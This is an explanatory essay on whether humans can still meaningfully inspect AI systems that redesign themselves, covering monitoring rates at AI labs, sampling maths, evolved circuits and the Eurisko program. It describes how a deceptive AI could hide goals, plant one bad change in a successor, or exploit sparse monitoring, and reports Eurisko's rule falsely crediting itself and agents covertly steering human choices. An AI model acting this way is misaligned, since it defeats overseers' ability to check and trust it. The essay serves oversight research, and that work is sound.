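# Whether inspecting an AI's design stays meaningful after many rounds of self-modification

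## What the question asks and what there is to inspect

Self-modification, in the broad sense, covers an AI system editing the code it runs on, changing the numbers that determine its behaviour, or doing the engineering work on the model that will replace it. Each version of the system is a generation, the next version is its successor, and the people who decide whether a generation may run or build the next one are its overseers. Overseers can watch how a generation behaves. They can also inspect its design, meaning its code, its architecture, its training recipe and the finished network. A system can behave well during a test and badly afterwards, and inspection should catch problems that the test misses. But after many rounds of self-modification, most of the design is the work of earlier generations. It is unclear whether people who inspect it still learn anything, or whether they are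 taking the AI's word that nothing is wrong.

People were arguing about this well before AI systems could do such work. In March 2012 Alexander Kruel, writing as XiXiDu on the forum LessWrong, posted *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, a long attack on the case for donating to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. An AI planning to take over the world would have to hide the plan from its makers, and Kruel thought it could not: "Lying is no option if your algorithms are open to inspection."

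The argument behind that line is stronger than the line itself. Kruel reasoned that an AI that improves itself efficiently has to understand its own workings. It also has to predict how an improved version will act, or it could not be sure that the new version would keep its values. Its makers could use the same method to predict what the AI itself will do. If the AI cannot predict what its successor will do, it is unclear how it would choose its improvements.

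The pseudonymous writer gwern called this naive. Malice in available source code may not be obvious, and gwern's example was the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that misbehaves. The code may also fail to prove what it seems to prove, and gwern cited a classic argument about compilers to support this. The inspectors may also have only a stub that the AI left for them to find. On prediction, gwern asked why nobody can predict their own chess program's next move. In general, people find out what a program will do by running it, and there may be no quicker way.

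Inspecting a program's design can rule out some actions even when it can't reveal exactly what the program will do. Anyone who has read a good chess program's rules module can say that it will not move a rook diagonally, though nobody can say which move it will play. Overseers mostly want to know what a system won't do. They don't need to predict every action if they can rule out a class of bad ones.

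Another commenter in the thread objected that the contest shows only that inspection fails for some software. The commenter argued that programmers can also write software that people can inspect reliably, and that operating-system kernels and compilers with proofs of correctness were already close. Someone replied that the question was what the AI would write, not what a careful programmer could write. That is still the right question, because after enough generations of self-modification the AI will have written the code being inspected.

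A similar dispute arose on the same forum under a 2014 discussion of whether an AI would keep its goals as it came to understand itself better. Optimists argued that an AI is not a black box, since its makers can look inside. A sceptic replied that past a certain complexity, the makers would not understand what they saw. The optimists answered that people would not read the AI by hand. They would use theorem provers, code checkers, sandboxes and logs of the AI's computations, and would sample the logs unpredictably so that the AI could not know which parts to falsify. The sceptic objected that a human brain, with its fixed and rather low limit, would still have to interpret the results. The sceptic suggested that someone with an IQ of 60 would learn little by using a lie detector on someone with an IQ of 150 who had something to hide. The optimists replied that every alternative also depends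 on a human brain in the end.

That answer is true but not very reassuring. A better answer to the sceptic is that the limit on what people can follow applies only to what a person has to inspect, which need not be the whole system. Nobody can follow a few million threads of code running at once, but many people can understand the sentence "this program never writes to that disk" and a short checker that confirms it. The sentence and the checker can both stay short as the system grows. However, someone has to state the property that matters in a form a tool can check, and "has no plans to deceive us" is much harder to state that way than a rule about disks. The optimists also had in mind an architecture that computes with explicit probability graphs so that auditors can trace each decision. An AI that redesigns itself would have to keep using that architecture.

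### Four ways for an AI to change itself

What an inspector can examine depends on what has changed. In the oldest picture of self-modification, a program rewrites its own source code. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) claimed in *Re: AI*, a message to a mailing list, to have invented the term "seed AI" for such a program. A seed AI understands its source code and can rewrite the code and its architecture. It uses the intelligence it gains to do this again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build better hardware.

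Here the inspector has about the best materials anyone could ask for. Source code is text. An inspector can read it, compare the new version with the old line by line, run either one under test, and prove some things about it. Still, self-modifying code has an awkward history. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, noted that its typical use is obfuscation: programs rewrite their own text, and leave the underlying algorithm alone, to frustrate reverse engineers or to slip computer viruses past detection software. So a program can change nearly every line and do just what it did before. (It can also change one character and do something else entirely.)

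Yampolskiy expected an AI that keeps getting better at improving itself to change substantially. Most of its source code might differ from one generation to the next, so much that he wondered what "self" still referred to. A line-by-line comparison is then of little use, because it returns nearly the whole new program. Many self-rewriting programs would never change that much. Yampolskiy's example is an optimising compiler applied to its own source. The first pass might gain 20% and the second 3%, and after a few more the gains stop, so inspectors could keep up with the changes.

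Most AI agents of 2026 consist of a model, which is a trained neural network, and ordinary software around it, called the scaffold or harness. The scaffold gives the model its instructions and carries out the actions the model outputs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, sorts self-improvement methods by which of the two they modify, and further sorts scaffold changes by whether they affect prompts, memory, tools or the scaffold as a whole. An agent that edits only its scaffold leaves the model unchanged.

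Scaffolds are easy to inspect. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) uses the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, Inspect, as its example. A scaffold in Inspect consists of a chain of processing steps, a list of tools and a sandbox configuration file, all of it text with a version history. The framework's standard agent reasons, acts and observes in a loop. It can use a command line and Python, so it routinely writes and runs its own diagnostic programs in the middle of a task.

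*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* argues that an unchanged model file does not show that a system is the same one that passed inspection last month. The paper's mathematics assumes that the range of changes a system can come up with depends on its scaffold, so rewriting the scaffold can widen that range without touching the model. A system with a frozen model could then still improve in jumps. The paper does not measure this dependence, but the assumption is hard to dispute, because a fixed model with a command line, a long memory and a hundred copies of itself will do things that it could not do in a chat window.

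Some systems also let the agent edit the editing procedure. *SIA* (2026) describes one called Hyperagents, in which the agent can revise the rules for improving itself while the model stays fixed. An inspector can read those rules too, but can't tell from the text alone what the model will do with them. If a rule is "Find your weakest tool and replace it", the model determines which tool is replaced and with what.

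*SIA* presents a system that first edits its scaffold until further edits stop helping, and then changes the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that determine what a neural network computes. A single artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and responds if the total is high enough. Suppose a neuron has two inputs that are either 0 or 1, a weight of 1 on each, and a threshold of 1.5. Anyone can see from these numbers that it responds only when both inputs are 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it would respond when either is 1. But in a network with hundreds of billions of weights, arranged in layers so that each layer's output is the next layer's input, few weights have a job that anyone could name. A training program, not a person, sets the weights. It starts from random numbers, measures how wrong the network's outputs are, adjusts each weight slightly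 in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the measurement and adjustment an enormous number of times.

When an AI's weights change, an inspector can have every weight from before and after, along with the data and the reward signal that drove the change. Subtracting the old weights from the new is easy, but it only produces another list of hundreds of billions of numbers. To work out what those numbers mean, the inspector needs interpretability, the research that tries to explain what a network computes by studying its weights and internal activity. A typical study records the activity on many inputs, looks for a pattern that accompanies some concept, and then alters the pattern to see whether behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Such work gives only partial explanations, so the inspector has complete access to the weights without fully understanding them. Neither side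 had this situation in mind in 2012.

In the remaining kind, which laboratories talk about most, AI systems do the work of training a successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own, and states that "We are not there yet". It also reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its AI systems. Yampolskiy would class such mixed teams of people and machines as indirect self-improvement. For an inspector, the difference is one of degree and depends on how much of the design came from people who can explain it.

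Inspectors of a newly trained successor can examine its weights, along with the training code, the data, the reward rules and the record of the experiments that led to them. People can read these training materials far more easily than weights, but a network can be faulty even if the materials show no visible fault. Inspectors can no longer, however, learn what changed by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. The result is uninformative if training started from fresh random numbers, and the subtraction is impossible if the architecture is different.

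### Whether anyone understood the first version

People who worry about repeated self-modification tend to assume that humans understood the first generation of the AI but stopped understanding it in some later generation.

That is a fair premise for a seed AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) laid out a plan for a benevolent self-improving AI whose programmers build its goal system deliberately, part by part, for reasons they can give. But he warned that the plan's diagrams of goals and choices resemble the AI's thoughts only about as much as a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind. A table of assumptions lists "human-observable cognition" among those that a careful designer should not rely on. The safer assumption is "opaque cognition", under which an AI that tried to hide hostile thinking would probably succeed.

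Yudkowsky worried that a seed AI whose goals had gone wrong could plan to disguise them, carry out the plan, and look normal from then on. Anyone who inspected only the latest version would find nothing. The proposed remedy was a "flight recorder". If the hardware is fully deterministic, and the developers log every outside input to the nearest clock tick, they can reconstruct the AI's exact state at any past moment. Later inspectors with better tools could search those states for the moment the intention to hide first appeared, so an AI would have to fool all future tools as well as the present ones.

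The recorder is a clever idea, but it has to run from the first version that can access its own source code, and no analysis tool that the AI could have touched is fully trustworthy. Yudkowsky thought that completely verifying a three-year-old project might take three years. Weekly snapshots would take less storage but might miss the relevant thought. Overseers who keep the lineage, a stored record of every generation and the changes that produced it, have much more to inspect than those who keep only the newest version. But in a neural network, a recorded thought would be a pattern of numbers like any other, and the recording is useful only to someone who can recognise it.

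The developers of a first-generation neural network know its architecture, because they or their tools wrote it, and they know the training recipe. But they do not know what most of the weights do, even before any self-modification. The premise that developers start out understanding the whole system and later lose that understanding is therefore false for present systems.

This also undoes Kruel's dilemma, which assumes that an AI must understand itself to improve itself. Human engineers produce better networks without such understanding by changing the recipe, training, testing, and keeping what scores well, and an AI can do the same to its successors. As Kruel saw, it would be risking its own values, so a cautious AI might refuse. An incautious AI that went ahead would have no method for predicting what its successors will do, so people could not borrow one from it.

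For neural networks, the question is whether a partial understanding shrinks, holds steady, or grows from one generation to the next. It could grow, because inspection tools also improve and AI systems can help improve them.

### When a pass means something

"Can people still learn anything?" needs a sharper form. Inspection always yields some facts, such as the size of a file, and those facts may have no bearing on whether the design is safe to run. An inspection is informative if a flawed design is clearly less likely to pass it than a sound one. In symbols, P(pass | flaw), the probability that a flawed design passes, has to be well below P(pass | sound), the probability that a sound one does. What overseers want to know is the chance that a design is flawed given that it has passed, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

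P(flaw | pass) = P(pass | flaw) × P(flaw) ÷ [P(pass | flaw) × P(flaw) + P(pass | sound) × P(sound)]

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 designs in a batch of 1,000 have a serious flaw, so the chance that a design is flawed is 10% before inspection. Suppose also that sound designs always pass. If inspection catches 90% of the flawed designs, 10 of them pass alongside the 900 sound ones, and the chance that a passing design is flawed falls to 10 in 910, or about 1.1%. If inspection catches only 10% of them, 90 pass, and the chance falls only to 90 in 990, or about 9.1%.

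| Inspection | Flawed designs that pass | Sound designs that pass | Chance that a passing design is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of flaws, passes every sound design | 10 | 900 | 1.1% |
| Catches 10% of flaws, passes every sound design | 90 | 900 | 9.1% |
| Rejects nine designs in ten at random | 10 | 90 | 10% |

The bottom row is there because a high catch rate alone is not enough. An inspector who rejects nine in ten designs without looking also catches 90% of the flaws, but a pass from that inspector is no evidence that a design is sound. Something similar could happen with designs nobody can explain. If inspectors reject whatever they don't understand, they reject sound designs along with flawed ones, and the overseers either stop development or start approving designs without scrutiny.

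The same rule applies to the AI's own report. If a sound AI and a flawed AI would both report that all is well, the report leaves the chance of a flaw at 10%, however detailed it is. Passing an inspection with a 10% catch rate lowers that chance only slightly, even if a large team spends several months on the inspection and produces a thick document, because only the catch rate affects the estimate.

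The catch rate depends on the design being inspected and the kind of flaw it has, as well as on the inspectors and their tools. After many generations, that design is one that other AI systems produced. The question is what changes the catch rate over those generations. Suppose that an unchanged method catches 90% of flaws in the first generation and 10% in the fiftieth. Overseers who still rely on the original figure will put the chance of a flaw in a design that passes inspection at 1.1%, when it is 9.1%.

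## When more is built than people can read

Inspection can fail without any deceit or strange designs. If an AI writes more lines than its overseers have time to read, some will go uninspected, even if every line is clear and honest.

Suppose people read at a fixed rate r and the AI writes at rate w. People can read everything as long as w is no greater than r. Above that, they read a share r/w, and the unread part grows by w − r every day. If people were just keeping up and output then grew eightfold, they would read one eighth of it, and each day would add seven days' worth of unread material. A generation that took three months to build would leave 21 months' worth of unread material, and ten such generations would leave more than 17 years' worth. If output also doubled with each generation, the share that people read would fall below one in a thousand within seven generations.

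Suppose the hypothetical inspectors who caught 90% of flawed designs now read only a random eighth of the code. If they still notice 90% of the flaws in what they read, and each flawed design has its flaw in one place, they catch about 11% of flawed designs. Passing inspection then lowers the chance that a design is flawed only from 10% to about 9%, even though the inspectors are as skilled as before and the code is no harder to follow.

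The model is too pessimistic in some respects. Programmers delete and replace code, and there is usually no need to read a module that no longer runs. An exception is a deleted program that once filtered the training data, because it still shaped the weights. Engineers who no longer type code also have more time to read it. If one hour of review a day used to cover all the code and output grows eightfold, five hours a day will cover five eighths of it. But engineers can move their hours from writing to reading only once, because the working day is limited.

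The model is too optimistic in another way. When a person writes code, at least one human has thought it through before the review begins, whereas a reviewer of AI-written code may be the first human to look at it.

### How much code there is to read

The factor of eight comes from Anthropic, which reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Merging code means adding it to the shared codebase that the company uses. As of May 2026, Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the merged code, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent. By November 2026 the share had passed 90%, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

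Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, so the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. That makes it a poor measure of research progress, but the quantity of code still matters to anyone who has to read it. Some of the extra code is work that people would never have found time to do. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years to make them, and nobody has that long to review them.

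The company also reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck. This is partly good news for inspection, because code piles up only if it has to wait for human reviewers. The effect on inspection depends on how the company shortens the queue. Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer read each proposed change. If people respond by reading less themselves, human inspection will disappear along with the bottleneck. There are signs of this in an Anthropic document from February 2026, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, which warns that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

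None of these figures measures the share of merged code that a person has read. Even if Claude wrote 90% of the code, people could in principle read every line of that 90%, but the eightfold growth makes it unlikely that they read it as carefully as they read code in 2024.

People also let AI make decisions about what to build, which code review doesn't cover. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes an estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Pistillo and colleagues compare this with under 1% in February, and explain that "leads" means AI agents complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct the course and approve the result. A person can approve a result without having followed the choices that led to it.

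At OpenAI, the ratio of machine to human effort is growing too. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. By November, the ratio was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The ratio measures effort rather than output, but if an agent's workday produces about as much to check as a person's, each researcher has nearly six workdays of agent output to check every day, on top of any research.

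Faster progress leaves less time for inspections done once per generation, such as a thorough study of the finished network. The main outside evidence on this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the faster pace means more frequent generations, rather than bigger steps between them, inspectors have about half as long for each one.

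### How much activity people look at

AI agents leave transcripts, which record the instructions an agent received in a session, its reasoning, the commands it ran and their output. Other AI systems, called monitors, go through the transcripts and flag those that look harmful or suspicious. People then read a few of the flagged ones.

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people at Anthropic review about 0.0001% of agent activity, or less. They get there from three figures that Anthropic has published. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. That is one to two in every thousand. And people read about 50 a week. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but the first two figures imply it:

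- If the monitors flag two in a thousand, the total is 100,000 ÷ 0.002, or 50 million transcripts a week. People read 50 of the 50 million, which is 0.0001%.
- If the monitors flag one in a thousand, the total is 100,000 ÷ 0.001, or 100 million a week. People read 0.00005%.

So on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, the only one the calculation covers, a person reads one transcript in every one or two million. The same paper infers from OpenAI's own reporting that monitors there escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions for review, a share at least ten times as large but still very small.

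People may read more than 0.0001% of the code, because an agent can produce a long transcript and no code, or a hundred pages of failed attempts followed by a two-line fix that an engineer reads closely. Reviewing code and reviewing transcripts also catch different faults. Code review can reveal that a program does something it shouldn't. If an agent ran an experiment nine times and reported only the run that came out well, the code might be flawless, but a reviewer could find the problem in the transcript.

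Oversight could be good even if people read such a small percentage of transcripts. If the monitors reliably picked out the worst 50 in 50 million, people would be reading the right ones. But at that percentage, oversight depends almost entirely on the monitors and on the automated filtering and summarising that reduce 100,000 flags to 50. (A later section covers whether AI systems can do this job.) How well the final steps work is not known. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic did not extensively evaluate its summaries or its human review.

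The shortage is partly a staffing choice. If each flagged transcript took a person ten minutes, reading 100,000 a week would take about 420 full-time staff, which is a lot but not unreasonable for a company with Anthropic's resources. Reading all 50 million transcripts at the same speed would take more than 200,000 people, which is more than any company would hire for the job.

An emergency would strain a small team more than a steady load does. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at once. A team that reviews 50 a week would need nearly two years to clear them. A team would surely read faster in a crisis. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a person began reviewing a flag three minutes after the monitor raised it, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

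### Reading is not yet understanding

In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, OpenAI warned that careless recursive self-improvement could leave people "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". The company proposed international technical standards, including standards on which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that these would not be licences or approval requirements. Each government would decide whether to adopt them.

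The rate model covers only reading, but it bears on the warning about understanding because people who can't keep up with the work tend to read a summary of it instead. The journalist Kelsey Piper described a likely result, in which someone in charge of AI research receives an AI-written report on the next generation of models, and another arrives before they have finished the first. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argued that there isn't enough human attention to monitor the number of agents the companies want to employ. People then inspect the AI's account of the design instead of the design itself. Such accounts can influence people's decisions. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers gave AI agents a covert assignment to favour one option, and the people they advised chose that option 86% of the time.

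Falling behind may also make people worse at catching up. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that as people do less of the research, they could lose both the expertise and the opportunity to find problems. One employee Anthropic quotes had not written any code for about five months. A good engineer won't lose their skills in that time, but new engineers have mostly learned to judge code by writing it, so r in the rate model may fall if the next intake never writes any.

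### Reading less, but choosing well

One reply is that nobody has to read everything. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. They produced 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through them. Nobody needs to, because the solution was checked by machine and the proof can be right whatever the agents wrote along the way. Most of what goes into a new generation of AI has no such final check, but people can still read a sample of it.

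Sampling works better when faults are common. If a fraction f of items have a fault that the reader would recognise, the chance of finding at least one in n randomly chosen items is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 50 items, that is over 99% if one in ten is faulty, about 40% if one in a hundred is, and 5% if one in a thousand is. The total number of items hardly matters, so sampling can keep up with any amount of growth if the fault is widespread, such as sloppy error handling or a habit of exaggerating results. It is nearly useless against a single bad change, which may be all an AI needs to deliberately plant something in its successor. If there are a million changes, 50 random readings have a 1 in 20,000 chance of including the bad one.

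Overseers can improve the odds by deciding which parts matter most. Code that computes training rewards, runs safety tests, or switches monitors on and off deserves a human reader more than code that draws charts. A company could require a person to read every change to a short list of such files, and let the list grow only as fast as its readers can manage. That would bring w back down to r for those files. The weakness is that a change elsewhere might alter what a listed file does, so somebody has to check that it can't.

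The catch rate can also be measured instead of guessed. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, throughout the agents' activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. American airport security already does something similar by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray operators' screens. Apollo Research has run such tests on AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the authors know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Planting flaws would give a direct estimate of P(pass | flaw), but the estimate would probably be too low. The authors concede that people are more alert when they suspect a test, and the planted flaws are limited to those somebody was able to think of.

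Clearer code would also help. Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly on a par with it by the middle of 2026, and the company expected it to be better within the year. Its definition of good code includes being easy for another engineer to understand and build on. The staff don't fully agree, and they are comparing Claude's code with their own. If the company is right and AI-written code becomes twice as quick to read, the share that people can read rises from one eighth to one quarter, but the next doubling of output takes it back to one eighth. Code that is easy to build on may also still contain something unwanted.

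### Slowing the redesign down

The other way to restore the balance is to reduce w, but commercial pressure favors increasing it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude spends around 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input. Without that wait, a session could run five times as fast. Any company that keeps human readers in the process gives up that speed and will worry about rivals that remove them.

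Even so, the companies have begun to talk about slowing down. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until there are shared safety standards, and that he expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit progress, as Kahn reported. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

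A 90-day wait adds little reading time. If a generation takes 90 days to build and people can read an eighth of it in that time, the wait lets them read another eighth. To read it all, they would have to wait 630 days. Older models could also keep writing code during the wait, so the unread part would keep growing unless the company stopped them too. The gap is far larger for transcripts. At 50 a week, people would read about 640 in 90 days, while the agents would produce at least 640 million.

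Waiting has other benefits. In the meantime, the much stronger model can't add its own, presumably larger, output to what inspectors have to read. Inspectors can run tests that take weeks and watch the model work on tasks that don't involve its successor. Some faults will show up during that time even if no one has read the relevant part of the design. If inspectors do find a problem, the model won't yet have helped design the next generation, so withdrawing it will still be fairly simple.

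If the shortage is of understanding, a 90-day wait helps only if the inspectors have a way to use the time to understand more. They do for a long program in plain code, because they can read it. For a network whose weights nobody can interpret, they may know no more on the ninetieth day than on the first, unless they spend the time on better tools. A fixed wait also ends on schedule regardless of what anyone has learned. It would make more sense to tie the end of the wait to a result. The new model could start work on its successor once its overseers had caught, say, nine in ten of the flaws that an independent team had planted. A company with good inspectors might then wait three weeks and a company with poor ones a year, which seems appropriate.

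OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, instead addresses the gap in ability, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If such limits held, people would have a better chance of following any one piece of an AI's work, but not necessarily the time to follow all of it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a count of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Even if that many agents were no cleverer than their overseers, they would write far more than the overseers could read.

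## Working designs that people cannot explain

More readers and longer waits help only if reading a design lets people explain how it works. Some designs are short enough to read in one sitting, yet readers still can't tell how they work. The best-known example is a 1990s electronic circuit whose complete design is a string of 1,800 zeros and ones, about a page of type. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced it by artificial evolution, a search that randomly changes a population of designs and breeds from the ones that score best.

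### A circuit that nobody drew

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small cells that software can wire together in different ways. The experiment used a 10 × 10 corner of the 64 × 64 grid (Thompson 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). Each of those 100 cells could compute a simple function of the signals from its four neighbours and pass signals along. Eighteen bits per cell determined what it did.

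The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at five volts for one and at zero for the other. An engineer with a clock signal would find this trivial, but the circuit had no clock and no parts outside the chip, and many people thought it couldn't be done. Each cell on the chip reacts in under five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long.

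The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the design by how much its average output differed between the tones. The next generation consisted of the best design, unchanged, and 49 offspring of high-scoring designs, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes each.

No design in the first generation could do the task. The best design of generation 220 mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,550 the output waveforms would "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer", though the scores were climbing. The output looked right by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson took the best design of generation 5,000 as the final circuit. At five seconds per design, testing 5,000 generations of 50 designs takes about 14.5 days,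 which fits the two to three weeks Thompson reports.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. Tracing every path to the output seemed to rule out about half of them. A program then froze cells at constant values, one at a time, and kept each freeze that did no harm. This left 32 cells. Some of these had no path to the output on the wiring diagram, but freezing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case much worse. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

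Human engineers have to avoid such tangles, so they split a system into parts that someone can understand, restrict how the parts interact, and then do the same at a higher level. Thompson points out that these restrictions exist to make design manageable for people. The score in the experiment measured only output voltage, so a design with separate, nameable parts scored no higher than a tangle that did the job equally well. The cells also did not have to behave as digital logic, and the search used them as the analogue amplifiers that they physically are.

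Training a neural network also selects by results, and so does an AI that tries out changes to its successor and keeps whatever scores well. Either process can produce an obscure design without aiming for one. A network is still hard to understand, but its inspectors have the whole design in front of them, whereas Thompson's mysterious cells worked through physical effects that the design file left out. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and a 60-watt bulb placed near the chip was enough to cause errors. A file of weights leaves out nothing comparable, since anyone can run a copy on another machine and get nearly the same outputs.

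### A useful answer without an explanation

Researchers later re-examined the circuit with many more tools. They routed internal signals to outside pins, measured the power consumption, simulated the circuit, and rebuilt it from separate chips. Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt version ever worked.

The researchers found that the circuit settles into fixed values within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high and shows no activity until the input drops again. Within 200 nanoseconds of that drop, the output has responded correctly to how long the input was high, so something must have stored the length of the pulse while the circuit was idle. They guessed that some stray capacitance was slowly charging but couldn't confirm it. They had more success explaining the puzzling cells, which sit on or beside the paths of timing-critical signals and slightly alter their delays.

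They also searched the record of earlier generations for the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all, and compared it with its immediate predecessor, which did not. The two had identical logic diagrams but differed in details such as where a cell took an input that it did not use. Someone approving changes by comparing logic diagrams would have seen no difference in the generation where the ability appeared.

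The researchers still answered the question an engineer would most want answered, which is whether the circuit will keep working. A strange circuit might work for months and then drift into different behaviour, and a short test would never reveal it. But this circuit returns to the same stable logic state every time its input goes high, so problems are very unlikely to build up slowly. The researchers learned this about what the design won't do without knowing how it does its job. They were lucky that the circuit resets itself, because the score didn't reward that, and a tangled circuit without this feature would have been much harder to show to be reliable.

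### A program that rewrote its own rules

Unlike Thompson's circuit, Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976, redesigned itself to a limited extent. It worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could write new ones, including rules about how to write rules. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program designed fleets that won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours of running time and removed rules that seemed bad. He credited about 60% of the 1981 win to himself and 40% to the program.

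Experienced players jeered at Eurisko's fleets, but the odd designs were easy to understand once someone pointed out the rule behind them. In this game, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit removed only one person, which left enough crew to run the ship.

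Another rule that Eurisko wrote, one of its first, soon scored 999 on a usefulness scale that went up to 1,000. Lenat's team examined the rule and could not see what was so good about it. They found the answer only by monitoring it as it ran. Whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. This also falsified the program's record of what had produced what, which an inspector would need to reconstruct the history. An ordinary safeguard would have been useless because the rules had access to all of the program's code, so Lenat settled on a small layer of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify.

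Eurisko also has a reputation as a program that nobody could work out from its papers, though the evidence for this is mixed. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, called the techniques of its predecessor, AM, "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". In the forum thread *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a programmer who wanted to rebuild the program spent half an hour with the papers and could not tell what its main loop looked like. The 1983 paper does describe the loop, in which Eurisko chose a topic, then a task within it, then a rule to apply, and reviewed the outcome at each level. But Eurisko had no single procedure for applying the rules. It picked a procedure to suit each task and occasionally built a new one.

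Half an hour is not long, and someone at MIT's AI laboratory did build a reimplementation in the 1980s. The bigger obstacle was that Lenat never released the code. It turned up in 2023, after Lenat's death, in an archive of old Stanford files. White_Flame describes it as dense and often uncommented in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, and adds that another enthusiast got it running with almost no changes. So most of the mystery came from missing files and poor documentation, which are much easier to prevent than a tangled design.

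Lenat found that Eurisko always introduced bugs when it modified its own control code, and that changes to any large lump of code nearly always broke it. But when the code was in small labelled pieces, each with a known format, purpose and typical running time, the changes almost always made sense. The structure that helped people read the program also helped the program improve itself. An AI that improves by editing code would therefore have a practical reason to keep its code tidy, even if no person ever read it. This reason does not apply to weights, because a training program can improve a network by adjusting billions of unlabelled numbers.

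### Chips that look like QR codes

Engineers already use AI-designed hardware that they can't fully explain. Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design…* that designing radio chips by hand takes years of expertise and usually starts from familiar shapes. Their group at Princeton, led by Kaushik Sengupta, instead uses an AI that starts from what the chip has to do and works backwards to a layout (Princeton University, 2025).

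Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* quotes Sengupta as saying that one amplifier looked "more like an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code" than the usual symmetrical layout. The prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta told the trade magazine The Engineer. The approach has since spread. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) reports on a method from the University of Southern California that reaches designs beyond traditional chip engineering.

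"Cannot really understand" here means that people cannot give a reason for each patch of metal, as a human designer could. Physicists have known the equations that govern these structures since the nineteenth century, and anyone with enough computing power can calculate what a given layout will do. The missing reasons hardly matter for a radio chip that measures well, because the buyer cares about a short list of properties, and a laboratory can measure all of them across the whole range of frequencies the chip will ever handle.

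A general-purpose AI has no such short list. Its inputs include any text that anyone might write and any situation an agent might run into, and nobody can test all of those the way one can sweep through frequencies. The less complete the tests, the more overseers need an explanation of the design to cover the untested cases. But refusing every design that lacked an explanation would have ruled out Thompson's circuit and Sengupta's amplifiers, which work.

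### Explaining a result afterwards

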